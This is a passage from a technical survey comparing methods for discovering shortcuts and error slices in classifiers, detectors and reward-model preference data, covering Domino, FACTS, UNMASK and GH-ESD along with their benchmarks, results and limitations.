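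However, a much simpler method, grouping examples by true class and predicted class, found correlation slices better than Domino's mixture model did. This grouping is much like dividing an error set by class.

*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) first makes the shortcut stronger by training a network with a heavy penalty on its weights, which limits the network to simple rules. It then clusters each class by that network's outputs and the CLIP embeddings. It names the clusters using keywords from automatic captions, giving names such as "birds: water".

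Both papers score slices by precision@*k*. Each planted slice *s<sub>i</sub>* is compared with the discovered slice that matches it best:

$$\text{Precision@}k = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\max_j \frac{|\text{top}_k(\hat s_j)\cap s_i|}{k}$$

Here *l* is the number of planted slices, and top<sub>*k*</sub> means the *k* most typical members of a discovered slice. If the discovered slices that best match two planted slices have nine and seven correct images among their top ten, precision@10 is 0.8.

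Domino and FACTS both scored 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.9 on CelebA. NICO++ was a harder test. It contains photographs of six classes in six contexts, and each class usually appears in its own context, which leaves 30 minority groups. With a 95% correlation, FACTS scored 0.62 and Domino 0.27. But the score covers only ten images per slice. On average, FACTS's best match for a planted slice recovered only 34% of it, so a slice can score well and still make a poor training group.

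### What people conclude from a slice

Someone who plants a slice knows its name, but a user has to guess a slice's name from its images. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people guess correctly. The researchers asked 15 computer science students to look at 20 images at a time and describe where an object detector failed. The images came from a slice found by Domino or a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the detector's errors.

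The researchers then collected new images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the whole class. By this standard, 73% of the descriptions were correct with Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant.

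How well a description fitted the slice barely predicted whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that slice discovery picks out the errors within a group and leaves out the successes. Suppose a detector finds 80% of all giraffes and 80% of the 100 giraffes behind fences. The 20 it misses behind fences look alike, and a slice of those 20 makes fences seem to be the problem, although the detector does no worse on giraffes behind fences.

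People also disagreed about what the images in a slice had in common. Three participants described each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. AGRO's annotators could often recognize further members of a group, but the study did not check their explanations against new data. A person's explanation of SpRAy's heatmap clusters should be treated with the same caution.

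Automatic descriptions still need this check. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters an object detector's errors and uses language models to question a vision model about each error and its surroundings. In one example, a detector mistook three barrels for a car, and the surroundings showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle sidecar. The sidecar is a plausible cause, but confirming it would require other pictures of barrels and sidecars. VISLIX therefore lets users define new slices in words and see how the detector performs on them.

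### How UNMASK works

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start with the names. Their method, which they released in August 2026, looks for shortcuts in text classifiers:

1. **Propose.** The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
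2. **Clean up.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches the description, and GPT-4o corrects it if necessary. The method then merges near-duplicates.
3. **Test the association.** The code runs on all the sampled texts. A pattern survives if it predicts a label on one part of the data, after a correction for the number of tests, and again on a held-out part. The ten highest-scoring patterns go forward.
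4. **Screen the classifier.** Among texts with a different true label, the classifier must predict the associated label more often when the pattern is present than when it is absent.
5. **Intervene.** GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label without seeing the original one. The classifier counts as using the pattern if its probability for the associated label falls by more than three points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

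Step 3 measures association with the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a label when the pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. On MNLI, 53% of pairs with a negation word in the second sentence are contradictions, so the odds are 0.53/0.47, or 1.13. The odds ratio is 2.86, so the odds without a negation word are 0.39, which means 28% of those pairs are contradictions. UNMASK's list of negation words includes *not* and contractions such as *don't*, so it covers far more pairs than the four words in the standard MNLI groups.

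The code from step 1 also provides discovered groups, because running it on the training set shows which texts contain each pattern.

### Results on language inference

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI, and ten survived step 3. Three were kinds of word overlap, which predict entailment. Six involved negation or words such as *always*, which predict contradiction. The last was a second sentence much longer than the first, which predicts a neutral pair. The intervention confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. The drop is the average fall, in points, in BERT's probability for the associated label.

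| Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Drop | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | 11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| *There*, *is*, *was* or *are* in the first, *no* or *none* in the second | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | Yes | No |
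| *Always*, *all* or *every* in the first, *never*, *none* or *no* in the second | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | No | No |

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. But BERT's drop was almost as large as for negation in general, which passed the test. Negation had 421 edited pairs, while this pattern had only 27. They estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, so BERT may well use this pattern too.

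Several of the nine confirmed patterns also overlap, and the edits remove all the patterns in a text together, so each drop is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

The edits can also change the meaning. A reviewer judged that five of 50 edited MNLI pairs had drifted from their original label, for example because *never* had become *rarely*. If all five had become neutral, a perfect classifier's probability for the original label would fall by up to 10 points on average, which is similar to the drops in the table. Reassuringly, RoBERTa's probability hardly changed on the same edited pairs for three of the patterns that BERT used.

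Using the confirmed patterns to correct BERT raised its accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, from 52.4% to 65.0%. The most successful method trained BERT alongside a small model that was given only the patterns, so that BERT gained less from learning them. However, the patterns did not help with every training method. Retraining only BERT's last layer on groups built from them lowered worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 62.1% to 37.9%.

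### A feature the model uses may belong to the task

On CivilComments, all ten of UNMASK's patterns passed the intervention. Six contained words for religious, racial or other identities, which are the intended shortcuts. Retraining BERT's last layer with the discovered groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 59.0% for ERM and a published 70.1% with human group labels.

Removing a list of insults such as *idiot* and *stupid* had the largest effect, lowering the predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, but a classifier that relies too heavily on them will miss hostility in politer language. The intervention shows that a model uses a feature, but a person has to decide whether the model should use it.

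A control experiment on film reviews gave the opposite result. Words such as *terrible* and *excellent* had average odds ratios of about five, but none of the 13 patterns that could be tested passed the intervention. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this correct, because these words express the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect. A simpler explanation is that each edited review had to keep its sentiment, so other words still indicated it. Erasing the directions for these patterns from BERT's features reduced accuracy on IMDB reviews from 92.1% to 72.2%, so BERT evidently relied on the information even though it did not need those particular words.

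### Preference data without a target model

Researchers can use the same approach to search for shortcuts in the data behind reward models, which score a chatbot's responses and guide its training. Ravuru and Srivastava applied UNMASK's proposal and association steps to RewardBench2, a benchmark of chosen and rejected responses. They had no target model to verify against, so the results describe the benchmark, not the behaviour of any reward model.

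The table gives one or two patterns for each of the six subsets. The last two columns show how often responses with and without the pattern had the stated outcome. The final column is calculated from the odds ratios.

| Subset | Pattern in the response | Outcome | With pattern | Without pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 82% | 42% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 81% | 41% |
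| Safety | An apology | Chosen | 89% | 24% |
| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 86% | 21% |
| Factuality | Markdown headings | Chosen | 47% | 24% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 84% | 72% |
| Precise_IF | None of 95 candidates survived | – | – | – |

UNMASK thus recovered links with length and formatting that other researchers had documented. But in Focus and Ties, long responses are more likely to be rejected, whereas reward models usually prefer them. That preference would lower a reward model's score on these subsets, and simply preferring short answers would raise it. The Safety result may not be spurious, since an apology often comes with a refusal, and refusing may have been the right response.

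The empty result for Precise_IF could mean that the subset has no surface shortcuts, or that it has some that GPT-4o did not propose or could not write as code.

Other studies have tested reward models directly. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to strengthen one of five suspected biases at a time. Preference models favoured the version with more list formatting 89.5% of the time. In the training data, when only one of two responses had this formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. But a strong preference is not always a bias, since the reward models disagreed with human judges on only about 15% of the formatting tests, compared with more than half of the tests for vagueness and jargon. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that length bias, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted in five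 high-quality reward models.

These studies chose most of their biases in advance. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to compare two responses and make open-ended proposals about which behaviours might explain the difference in reward. The researchers then test each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Behaviours that GPT-4o proposed changed both rewards in the expected direction 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Smaller language models trained on the results of such tests reached 38% to 48%, so more than half of their proposals still failed.

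### How GH-ESD works

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) applies the name-first approach to object detection and segmentation, where a model can make both correct and incorrect predictions on a single photograph. The method has three stages.

First, it collects hypotheses. Given a description of the task, a language model lists likely failures, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses.

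Second, the vision-language model checks every object or error against each hypothesis. If *z*<sub>yes</sub> and *z*<sub>no</sub> are its scores for answering "yes" and "no", the match is

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Third, the method tests whether errors become more common as the match gets stronger. It sorts the objects with a match above 0.5, fits a line to the errors within a sliding window, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

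This threshold is easy to pass by chance. If a window has five objects with matches of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 4, which is 20 times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter test based on rank correlation, which had about the same F1 score on their benchmark (0.78 against 0.77).

That benchmark, GESD, has 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation. Three computer vision researchers defined the slices based on the errors five models made on about 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to slices. To remove other failures, Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions for every object outside these slices with the correct answers. This makes scoring cleaner, but it also makes the task easier, because few other errors remain that could seem to support a false hypothesis.

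On detection, GH-ESD had a precision@10 of 0.73. HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags such as colour and size, scored 0.63, and an adapted version of FACTS scored 0.28. On segmentation, GH-ESD scored 0.805. GH-ESD used only 102 hypotheses, compared with HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations, and a larger share of its hypotheses matched real slices (74% against 36%). Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that generated GH-ESD's hypotheses, also judged these matches.

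GH-ESD also scored 1.0 on Waterbirds and CelebA and 0.69 on NICO++ with a 95% correlation. However, the language model's prompts contained strong hints about the shortcuts the method was supposed to discover. The Waterbirds prompt described the birds as pasted onto different backgrounds, and the NICO++ prompt listed all six contexts.

Fine-tuning a detector with group DRO and a discovered slice of bicycles partly hidden by people raised average precision on bicycles to 33.6, compared with 28.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. But the group DRO run also used a learning rate five times as high, which may account for some of the gain.

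### Splitting first or naming first

Splitting first can uncover a distinction that nobody would have proposed. Learning to Split, for example, found one based on activity in other toxicity tests, which a language model that saw only the chemical compounds might never have suggested. But someone then has to interpret the split, and may settle on a convincing but wrong description.

Naming the shortcut first produces claims that anyone can test on new data, but it misses any shortcut the proposer does not suggest or cannot express. UNMASK can't find shortcuts in topic or style that no simple rule captures. On CivilComments, it found six of the eight annotated identities but missed *male* and *female*. GH-ESD depends heavily on its language model's priors. Its precision@10 on GESD was 0.62 with only the hypotheses from the task description and 0.21 with only those from the images.

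GH-ESD's one complete failure in segmentation was a slice of surfboards on land, which the segmentation model missed because surfboards usually appear near water. This is the same kind of shortcut as the background in Waterbirds.

The two approaches could be used together. A language model could propose descriptions for the examples in a learned split, and the user could then test each description on data that wasn't used to learn the split. That data would need to include examples the model gets right as well as those it gets wrong, or the test would repeat the mistake in the giraffe example.

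Even a correct description may identify a hard subset instead of a shortcut. GESD includes a slice of blurry faces that detectors miss. Errors probably increase with blur, so the slice should pass GH-ESD's trend test. It might also pass an intervention test, since sharpening the photographs might correct the errors. But the detectors fail because blur removes detail they need, whether or not blur is linked to the label in the training data. Missed surfboards on land do indicate a shortcut if water predicts surfboards in the training data and the model finds the same board when it is moved from sand to water. UNMASK checks for both the association and the effect of an intervention, whereas GH-ESD tests only whether errors increase with how well images match the description.
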